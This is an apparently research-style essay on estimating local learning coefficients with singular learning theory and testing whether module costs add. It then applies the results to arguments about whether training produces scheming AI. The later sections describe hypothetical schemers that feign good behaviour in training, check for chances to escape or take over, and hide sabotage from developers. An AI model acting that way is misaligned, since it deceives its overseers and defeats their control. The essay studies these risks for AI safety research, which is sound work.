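$$p(w)\propto\exp\Bigl(-n\beta L_n(w)-\tfrac{\gamma}{2}|w-w^*|^2\Bigr),\qquad \beta=\frac{1}{\log n}.$$

The number $\beta$ is called the inverse temperature. Because it is below 1, the samples spread further from the solution than under the ordinary posterior. The term with $\gamma$ works like a spring that keeps them close to $w^*$. The estimate is the average excess loss of the samples, multiplied by $n\beta$:

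$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)]-L_n(w^*)\bigr).$$

The volume calculation explains why this works. When the multiplicity is 1, volume accumulates at level $t$ of the excess loss at a rate proportional to $t^{\lambda-1}$, and the sampler weights that level by $e^{-n\beta t}$. Leaving out the spring, the average excess loss is

$$\frac{\int_0^\infty t^{\lambda}e^{-n\beta t}\,dt}{\int_0^\infty t^{\lambda-1}e^{-n\beta t}\,dt}=\frac{\lambda}{n\beta}.$$

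A higher multiplicity makes the estimate of the learning coefficient too low at finite $n$. For $u^2v^2$ on the square, with a million observations, even perfect sampling would give 0.42 instead of the true value of 0.5.

To draw the samples, Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which resembles ordinary training with added noise. With step size $\epsilon$, each step is

$$\Delta w=\frac{\epsilon}{2}\Bigl(-n\beta\,\nabla L_{\text{batch}}(w)+\gamma(w^*-w)\Bigr)+\text{Gaussian noise of variance }\epsilon .$$

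The gradient comes from a small batch of data, so each sampling step takes about as much compute as a training step. The early samples are discarded because the sampler takes time to settle.

The settings determine the loss scale at which the estimate applies. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) estimates the coefficient for a small network that learned addition modulo 53 from 40 percent of all pairs, about 1,100 examples. The standard temperature would make $n\beta$ about 160, but the paper uses $n\beta=2$, chosen by grid search, with $\gamma=5$. A direction counts for half its full value when its curvature is $\gamma/(n\beta)$, which is 2.5 with these settings and would be about 0.03 at the standard temperature with the same $\gamma$. Two studies can therefore report very different coefficients for the same network if their settings differ.

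### The error in a marginal cost

Suppose a network has a learning coefficient of 1,000 without a module and 1,010 with it, and each estimate has a random error of 2 percent. The difference then has a standard deviation of about 28, nearly three times the 10 that the module adds. Bringing it down to 1 would take an average over about 800 independent runs of each version. For Pythia-6.9B, a language model with 6.9 billion parameters, *Compressibility Measures Complexity* reports that one estimate took about 3.5 hours on an H200 GPU. At that rate, 800 runs would take about 2,800 GPU hours per version.

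Small errors in the loss also matter, because the estimator multiplies them by $n\beta$. With a million observations, $n\beta$ is about 72,000, so an error of 0.0001 in the average loss changes the estimate by about 7.

More runs do not remove bias. If both estimates are 3 percent too low, the difference is also 3 percent too low, which matters little. But if the estimate is 3 percent too low without the module and 2 percent too low with it, the measured difference is 19.8 instead of 10. Such unequal bias is plausible because a module can change how degenerate the solution is, and the samplers' bias depends on that degeneracy.

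### Tests against exact answers

Deep linear networks are the main test case because their exact coefficients are known. Lau and colleagues found that their estimates were accurate in such networks with up to 100 million parameters. Starting from trained weights instead of an exact minimum did not visibly reduce accuracy. However, they compared the estimates with the smallest coefficient among all the optimal parameters, which is only a lower bound on the coefficient at the parameters they sampled.

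Hitchcock and Hoogland removed that uncertainty in their 2025 benchmark by constructing parameters whose local coefficient they could calculate exactly. They tested "special" parameters, where the coefficient is as small as possible, in networks of four size classes, from about 100,000 to 100 million parameters. The largest class had 2 to 40 layers and widths of 500 to 3,000. They also tested "generic" parameters, which are usually less degenerate, but only in networks of up to about 10,000 parameters because the exact calculation becomes too slow in larger ones. Each experiment covered 100 learning problems with a million observations. They ran the samplers for 50,000 steps and discarded the first 90 percent.

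All five samplers reached an average relative error close to zero at some step size, but a significant fraction of the plain Langevin dynamics runs diverged at those step sizes. Two variants that adapt the step size to each parameter, based on the optimizers RMSProp and Adam, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and had a better combination of bias and variance. Their advantage was smaller at 100 million parameters and less clear at 100,000.

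The comparison of special and generic parameters matters most for measuring how much an extra module adds to the learning coefficient. Plain Langevin dynamics was accurate at generic parameters but consistently too low at special ones. The RMSProp and Adam variants were systematically too high at generic parameters. So if adding a module moves a network from one kind of solution to the other, the bias does not cancel when the two estimates are subtracted.

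Hitchcock and Hoogland also measured how often the estimates put two networks in the right order, and the two adaptive samplers again did better over a wider range of step sizes. Correct ordering is useful for tracking a network during training, but it gives less assurance that the estimates can show how much one extra module adds to the learning coefficient, because networks of random depth, width and rank usually differ by much more than one module.

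These results are harder to rely on outside linear networks. In a linear network, researchers can use the exact coefficient to find a step size that gives an unbiased estimate, but they have no exact coefficient for a language model. When the step size is too large, the RMSProp variant at least gives estimates that are obviously wrong, orders of magnitude above half the number of parameters. The benchmark also does not test degeneracy like the flatness of $w^4$, because a linear network's coefficient always equals half the number of directions that are not free. There is no theoretical guarantee either, because the usual convergence proofs assume a limit on how fast the gradient can grow, and linear networks with more than one layer violate it.

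Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, provides the closest thing to a measured marginal cost with a known answer. He trained two-layer linear networks with 100 inputs and 100 outputs, in which the number of hidden units matched the rank $r$ of the task. He estimated the coefficient at 20 ranks from 1 to 100, with ten repetitions each. The fitted curve has the terms $-0.429r^2+87.342r$, while the exact formula is $-0.5r^2+100r$. The differences between successive ranks follow from the two curves:

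| Component added | Exact increase in $\lambda$ | Increase from the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 99.5 | 86.9 |
| 50th | 50.5 | 44.9 |
| 100th | 0.5 | 2.0 |

In the estimates, later components clearly add less, so sampling can detect a large departure from additivity. The early increases are 11 to 13 percent too low, and the increase for the last component is four times the true value, although its absolute error is only 1.5. A curve through 20 widely spaced ranks also hides the noise that would affect a comparison of two neighboring ranks.

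Lakkapragada's polynomial models show that an estimator can fail to count some parameters. A polynomial of degree $d$ is a regular model with $d+1$ coefficients, so its learning coefficient is $(d+1)/2$, but the estimates were lower, especially when the inputs came from a narrow interval. A likely explanation is the loss scale. For inputs between $-0.5$ and $0.5$, high powers of $x$ are so small that 500 observations barely constrain their coefficients. Lakkapragada suggests instead that restricting the inputs makes the model singular, but it cannot, because two different polynomials of degree $d$ agree at no more than $d$ points and so cannot agree on a whole interval.

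### Circuits for modular addition

In October 2023, a hackathon project estimated learning coefficients for one-layer networks that had learned addition modulo a prime $p$. The estimates rose almost exactly linearly with $p$. Networks that had to memorize a random operation had larger coefficients, which rose roughly in proportion to $p^2$.

At the largest prime, the number of parallel circuits for different frequencies varied between 4 and 7 from run to run, but the estimated coefficients were all within about 10 percent of each other. If each circuit added the same amount, networks with 7 circuits would have had coefficients 75 percent higher than networks with 4. The estimates were also only about twice the theoretical value for a single circuit, although every network had at least four.

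The project proposed that the circuits are alternatives. If a few of them are enough to solve the task, the rest can vary freely, and the network's coefficient is the lowest coefficient of any sufficient set. This is the product rule instead of the sum rule. But the project also noted that networks with several circuits had a much lower loss than this explanation implies, so the extra circuits were useful.

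Another possibility is that complexity depends on the number of hidden units, and that networks of the same size divide the same units among more or fewer circuits. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, give some support to this. They study modular addition in a network with $K$ hidden units that square their input. Each unit has $2p$ input weights and $p$ output weights, with one free direction from rescaling them against each other. For solutions without special coincidences, and as long as $K$ is not too large, they predict

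$$\lambda=\frac{K(3p-1)}{2}.$$

Each unit therefore adds the same amount, 79 when $p=53$. (The formula appears to miss one free direction. Adding a constant to all the weights for the first number and subtracting it from all the weights for the second leaves every sum unchanged, which would lower the figure to at most 78.5.)

In Cullen and colleagues' experiments, the final coefficient rose linearly with $K$ at fixed $p$, and with $p$ at fixed $K$. They conclude that a wider network is not simply the smaller solution plus redundant units. This is the best recent evidence for additivity in a trained nonlinear network, but it concerns units, and a circuit may use many. The team also trained a new network at each width, so no experiment added a unit to an existing solution.

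The older project's results on width suggest the opposite. Its larger networks had only slightly higher coefficients, which increased less than proportionally with network size. The two studies used different architectures and training settings, and it is unclear which difference explains the disagreement.

Cullen and colleagues' formulas also show why two learning coefficients should be compared only when the same parameters are adjustable in both. Their formula for memorization holds the input weights fixed and gives at most $pK/2$, or about 27,000 for $p=53$ and $K=1{,}024$. Their formula for the solution that generalizes gives about 81,000. Yet the measured coefficient, averaged over 100 training runs, fell as the network began to generalize. The two formulas cannot predict the direction of this change because the first covers only the output weights and the second covers all the weights.

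For Lakkapragada's autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it, the estimated coefficients also grew linearly with the dimension of the data. A straight line fitted them with $R^2=0.998$ as the dimension rose from 1 to 100, so each extra dimension seems to add about the same amount to the coefficient. However, the compressed layer grew with the data's dimension, so every step changed both the task and the architecture.

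### Two tasks in one network

A student project trained a one-layer transformer on addition and multiplication modulo 113 at the same time. The training set always had 16,900 problems, and the share of addition problems varied between 30 and 70 percent. The project tested whether the learning coefficient would show separate stages as the network learned each operation.

On the test problems, the network began to generalize at different times for the two operations. But the estimated learning coefficient rose during memorization and then fell only once. The fall began earlier when one operation made up most of the training set.

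This is weak evidence against additivity. Two declines that overlap in time can look like one when their sum is measured, and sudden jumps in the loss made the curves noisy. Additivity concerns the size of the final coefficient, so testing it would require comparing that coefficient with those of networks trained on addition alone and on multiplication alone. The project did not report that comparison.

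### Features in the toy model of superposition

The toy model of superposition is a small network that has to store more features than it has hidden dimensions. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a version with six features and two hidden dimensions, where only one feature is active at a time. The network represents each feature as an arrow in the plane, and in good solutions the tips of the arrows form regular polygons.

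| Solution | Features represented | Exact $\lambda$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 5 | 7 | 0.06874 |
| 5-gon with a positive sixth bias | 5 | 8.5 | 0.06180 |
| 6-gon | 6 | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

Moving from the 5-gon to the 6-gon adds 3/2 to the coefficient. The sixth feature has two weights and a bias, which can vary without changing the output in the 5-gon but contribute 1/2 each in the 6-gon. The features' contributions are additive except for a single reduction of 1/2, because the whole figure can rotate without changing the output. The total for a polygon with $k$ features is therefore $(3k-1)/2$ in these two cases.

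The solution in the second row represents only five features but has the same coefficient as the 6-gon, so the coefficient is not simply the number of features represented. The solution's positive sixth bias lowers the loss slightly, and that bias and the two unused weights must then all take particular values.

These values are theoretical. When Chen and colleagues estimated the coefficient during training, it jumped each time the loss dropped. None of these steps measures how much an extra module adds to the coefficient at equal loss, because each solution fits the data better than the one above it in the table.

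### An experiment that would test additivity

Researchers have estimated learning coefficients for individual parts of a network. Hitchcock and Hoogland, for example, tracked single attention heads of a four-layer transformer during training. Testing additivity would require measuring the parts separately and together under the same settings, and accounting for the connections between them.

The earlier example of a linear network with two separate tasks shows what the measurements should be. All four measurements use the same trained weights and differ only in which weights the sampler may change.

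| Weights the sampler may change | Exact $\lambda$ |
|---|---|
| Module A only | 4.5 |
| Module B only | 4.5 |
| A and B, with cross-connections fixed at zero | 9 |
| All weights, including cross-connections | 18 |

The extra 9 in the last row comes entirely from the cross-connections, although comparing that row with the first two would suggest that the modules interact strongly. The third measurement is the control that separates the effect of the cross-connections from that of interaction between the modules. In a nonlinear network whose modules do exchange information, the experimenter would fix the cross-connections at their trained values instead.

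The sampler should use the same temperature, step size, spring strength and batches of data in every condition. Running it first on the linear example, where the true interaction is zero, would show how large an apparent interaction the sampler produces. If two modules each have a coefficient of 100 and every estimate has an independent error of 2 percent, the estimated interaction (the joint coefficient minus the two separate ones) has a standard deviation of about 4.9. Detecting an interaction of 5 at two standard deviations then takes about four repetitions, and smaller interactions take many more. The experiment also needs repeating on several independently trained networks.

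The earlier test for approximate additivity avoids subtracting large, noisy estimates. All the losses in its coupling term $C$ are computed on the same data, so much of the noise cancels. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) provides a method for estimating the local volume itself from a small number of samples, which offers another check.

Measuring a module's marginal cost requires another network, trained without the module to the same loss. Fixing the module at its trained values instead can give the wrong answer. In the subtracting example with ten weights, the coefficient is 1/2 whether the sampler varies $t$ or holds it at a positive value, so the marginal cost appears to be zero when it is actually $-2$.

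## The argument that extra machinery makes a solution improbable

Some AI safety researchers use complexity to estimate how likely training is to produce a deceptive AI system. Such a system would behave well in training for an ulterior reason, which seems to require machinery that an honest system doesn't need. If extra machinery makes a solution more complex, and training favors simple solutions, then training should be less likely to produce the deceptive system than the honest one.

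Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, calls a system a schemer if it performs well in training as a strategy for gaining power later. He puts the probability of scheming at about 25 percent for a capable, goal-directed system that understands its own training, if developers use baseline methods. He considers complexity arguments both for and against expecting schemers.

A schemer has to do extra reasoning. It has to work out that performing well in training serves its long-term goal, and keep checking whether it is time to escape or take over. If it also sabotages its developers' work in the meantime, it has to hide the sabotage.

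A schemer's goal, however, can be simpler than an honest system's. Almost any long-term goal gives a reason to scheme, so training can settle on whichever of these goals is easiest to represent. Carlsmith's *Simplicity arguments for scheming* discusses a toy calculation by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, in which a system's complexity is the sum of the complexities of its world model, optimization procedure and goal. In this calculation, a schemer and an honest system differ only in their goals.

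Carlsmith judges that the extra reasoning uses more of a model's resources than the simpler goal saves. He imagines a network that performs up to 10,000 steps in sequence on each input. If the decision to play along with training takes ten of them, it uses about 0.1 percent of the computation. He estimates that a concept such as honesty takes up at most 0.0001 percent of the parameters of a trillion-parameter model. He calls the comparison initial and hazy.

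The 0.1 percent is a share of running time, which the learning coefficient does not measure. In Murfet and Troiani's model of programs, reading an entry three times and voting takes longer but can lower the coefficient. To connect the argument to the learning coefficient, one needs a point that Carlsmith makes only in passing, that the extra reasoning may require extra parameters. One also needs the principle, which *Patterning* (2026) states, that the local learning coefficient determines which of several equal-loss solutions the posterior favors. The argument then has five premises:

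1. The deceptive solution contains a module that the honest solution lacks.
2. The network uses the module.
3. The module's learning coefficient adds to that of the rest of the network.
4. The module does not lower the loss enough to repay this cost.
5. Training favors the solutions that the Bayesian posterior favors.

Both solutions are parameter settings of one network, so the comparison is between two local coefficients.

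### Premises 1 and 2: an extra module in use

Carlsmith supports the first premise with an analogy to show that this kind of deception takes extra work compared with honesty. An innocent person only has to recall what they did on the night of a murder, while the murderer has to invent a story and keep it consistent.

But a capable system may already have the machinery for that work. One commenter on Belrose and Pope's *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) grants that deception is more complicated than honesty, but replies that anyone asking about a powerful AI system has already assumed that it can plan and deceive. Carlsmith similarly expects both honest and deceptive systems to represent concepts such as honesty and reward. The deceptive solution may then add only a few connections between parts that both solutions contain.

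The honest solution may also have machinery that the scheming one lacks. Carlsmith imagines two people who stack bricks for a million years, one for money and the other out of love for the work. He suggests the second might do better because of tastes and habits specific to bricks. He offers this as a speculative argument against scheming, but it also casts doubt on the first premise. If an honest system relies on such habits and a schemer replaces them with general reasoning, neither solution is the other with a module added.

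The case for the second premise is that a schemer behaves well because of its reasoning, so removing the reasoning should change its behavior. This may stop being true as training continues. Carlsmith notes that a model could store the conclusion "do well in training" instead of deriving it each time. Gradient descent might then reinforce that conclusion and remove the goal that led to it.

The check for a chance to escape is a harder case. If it returns "not yet" throughout training, removing it changes no output on the training data. If many settings of its parameters all give that answer, those parameters can vary freely and add nothing to the local coefficient. The coefficient depends only on behavior over the training distribution, so machinery for behavior that never occurs there may add nothing to it, however harmful that behavior would be later. Even a module that the network uses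 can leave the coefficient unchanged or lower it, as the subtracting module did.

### Premises 3 and 4: a cost that adds and stays unpaid

The third premise holds exactly for independent modules, and for circuits with separate weights whose errors cannot nearly cancel. In the podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (AXRP, 2024), Murfet explains why it is also natural to think of the coefficient as a count. When the loss is locally a sum of squares, the coefficient is half the number of values needed to specify the solution, and he says it is then rigorously connected to description length.

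Outside that setting, Murfet calls it "simply wrong" to identify the learning coefficient with description length. His example is error correction, which may give a longer but more robust program a lower coefficient. A module that reasons about training would also be far from independent, since it would read from the world model and the planner and probably share weight matrices with them. It could add less to the total coefficient than its separate coefficient because of reuse, or more because its connections constrain directions that were previously free.

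The fourth premise seems safe if both systems make the same predictions in training, because neither then has an advantage in loss. It is not enough for them to reach the same average loss.

Exact equality is a strong assumption, though, and a very small reduction in loss can offset the penalty for an extra module. At a billion observations, a module with coefficient 25 offsets its penalty if it lowers the loss by about half a millionth of a nat per observation. Carlsmith describes how this could happen. Careless human feedback rewards a system for appearing more aligned than it is, and once a model understands its training, turning it into a schemer may be the easiest way to improve its score. The extra reasoning could also make the score worse by taking computation away from the task.

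### Premise 5: gradient descent and the posterior

Stochastic gradient descent starts from one random setting of the weights and changes them in small steps, each based on a small batch of data. The posterior is a distribution over all settings of the weights, and no general theorem shows that networks trained by stochastic gradient descent follow it.

In the 2024 interview, Murfet says that researchers are "quite in the dark" about the inductive biases of gradient descent, meaning its tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit equally well. He reads Hubinger and Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, as using the biases of better-understood systems to reason about what training might do. He thinks this reasoning is enough to motivate experiments, but that Belrose and Pope are right to warn against drawing overconfident conclusions from it.

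In the earlier example $K(w)=(w+1)^2(w-1)^4$, the probability that gradient descent reaches a solution can differ greatly from the posterior probability near that solution. The solution at $-1$ has local coefficient 1/2, the solution at $1$ has 1/4, and the barrier between them peaks at $w=-1/3$. Gradient descent with small steps and no noise ends at $-1$ from any starting point left of the peak. If the starting point is uniform on $[-2,2]$, that happens 42 percent of the time, whatever the sample size. With a uniform prior on the same interval and a million observations, the posterior probability near $-1$ is only about 1 percent.

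Adding noise closes this gap in principle. Langevin dynamics, the noisy gradient descent used for the sampling estimates, samples from the posterior if it runs long enough with small enough steps. But the barrier has height 1.4, so at a million observations crossing it takes time on the order of $e^{1.4\text{ million}}$. The starting point therefore matters much more than the learning coefficient when the valleys are separate.

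The theory is more encouraging within one connected valley, where there is no barrier. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) studies how Langevin-type dynamics move along the set of perfect solutions. The noise pulls the parameters from parts of the set with few free directions toward parts with more, and the pull becomes extremely strong close to the parts with more. Where the learning coefficient is half the number of directions that are not free, the posterior also favors the parts with more free directions.

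The result assumes a small learning rate and a loss that is analytic, which rules out ReLU networks. It also concerns dynamics with added noise, whereas the randomness of ordinary stochastic gradient descent comes from the choice of batch. If a network fits the training data so well that every example's gradient is zero, that randomness disappears and the weights stop moving, while under Langevin dynamics they would continue to drift along the valley.

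Other work connects gradient descent to Bayesian inference more loosely. Levine cites a derivation by Khan and Rue that treats stochastic gradient descent and many other optimizers as approximations of a single Bayesian update rule. Because the derivation covers so many optimizers, it cannot by itself determine which solution each one reaches. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) points out that a standard model of gradient noise requires the loss to be quadratic near its minima. This assumption excludes the degenerate minima for which the learning coefficient differs from half the number of parameters.

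The experimental evidence is also indirect. Carlsmith cites work by Mingard and colleagues, who treat gradient descent as approximate Bayesian sampling and find that randomly initialized networks tend to compute simple functions. But they measure the simplicity of functions, and the local learning coefficient can differ between two parameter settings that compute the same function.

Belrose and Pope describe an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to fit the training data and fail on new data. These bad solutions scored below 53 percent on a test where chance was 50 percent. Many were close in parameter space to the solution that ordinary training found, which scored 98.5 percent. So gradient descent is highly selective among solutions that fit, but the experiment does not show that it selects them by their learning coefficient.

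The estimated coefficient jumps during training, which suggests that it tracks something real. These jumps are weaker evidence about the fifth premise, because that premise concerns solutions with equal loss and the loss usually changes when the coefficient jumps. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), which extends the theory to reinforcement learning, describes the theory as verified for Bayesian learning in small models but calls the link to stages in ordinary training conjectural.

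The premise may be least secure in reinforcement learning, because a model learns only from the behavior it happens to try. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* predicts that a model starting out with a short passage of scheming in its written reasoning would keep it. The essay argues that GRPO, a common training algorithm, explores too poorly to remove the passage and puts too little pressure on small inefficiencies. If that is right, extra machinery could persist even when its posterior probability is very low.

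### The argument that extra machinery is nearly free

The same gaps weaken the opposite argument, that a deceptive solution needs so little extra machinery that complexity hardly matters. For example, Carlsmith estimates how many parameters a model needs to point at a goal. Suppose a model has $2^{50}$ concepts that could serve as goals. Picking one out takes about 50 bits, so at one parameter per bit, a more complicated goal needs at most 50 extra parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model. Carlsmith uses the figure to show how few parameters a schemer saves by having a simple goal, but the same reasoning would imply that connecting an existing planner to an existing concept of training also takes few parameters.

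For a Bayesian learner, however, the posterior odds depend on the absolute difference in the learning coefficient, not on the module's share of the network. If the data constrain all 50 of the module's parameters in the ordinary way, the module adds 25 to the coefficient. At a million observations, the odds against a solution that includes it are then about $10^{150}$ to one, up to a constant factor. A module can therefore be a negligible part of the network and still be decisive for the posterior. Whether real training is sensitive to such a difference is again a question for the fifth premise, and Carlsmith thinks that differences of this size could easily be lost in the noise.

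An extra module with few parameters can still raise the learning coefficient by a large amount, because a single connection can constrain many previously free directions in the modules it joins. The bound of half a unit per added parameter does not rule this out, because it applies to the lowest coefficient in the enlarged model, which may belong to a solution where the module is off.

Hubinger's toy sum also depends on the third premise, that the complexities of the parts add. The claim that training prefers schemers because their goals are simpler depends on training favoring simplicity, as does the argument against schemers. Belrose and Pope object to the claim about schemers by pointing out that a network that overfits could compute something very simple, such as a constant, on all inputs outside the training set. By the same logic, training should prefer overfitting, but in practice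 networks generalize.

They believe that the known biases of training count against scheming. They argue that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which makes long chains of reasoning hard to implement. Networks also favor functions that change little when the input changes, while a schemer has to change its behavior sharply in response to a subtle cue. These claims are at least about trained networks rather than an idealized learner, but the essay states them too briefly to give much support to its estimate that the probability of scheming is perhaps 0.1 percent or less.

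### What survives

The performance version of the argument depends least on singular learning theory, because it requires neither additivity nor any link to the posterior. If the extra reasoning uses computation that the task needs, and this raises the loss, gradient descent works against that reasoning directly. The strength of this argument depends on how hard training optimizes. Carlsmith suggests that developers could strengthen it by putting models under time pressure or by making real chances to escape harder to tell from traps.

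The version about complexity can still hold as a comparison of two particular solutions. If both make the same predictions on the training data and the one with the extra module has the higher local coefficient, the posterior favors the other one given enough data. If the two also lie in the same connected valley, the 2026 result on Langevin dynamics gives some reason to expect noisy training with small steps to drift toward that solution too. But this argument requires calculating or measuring both coefficients, because an extra module alone does not establish which is higher.
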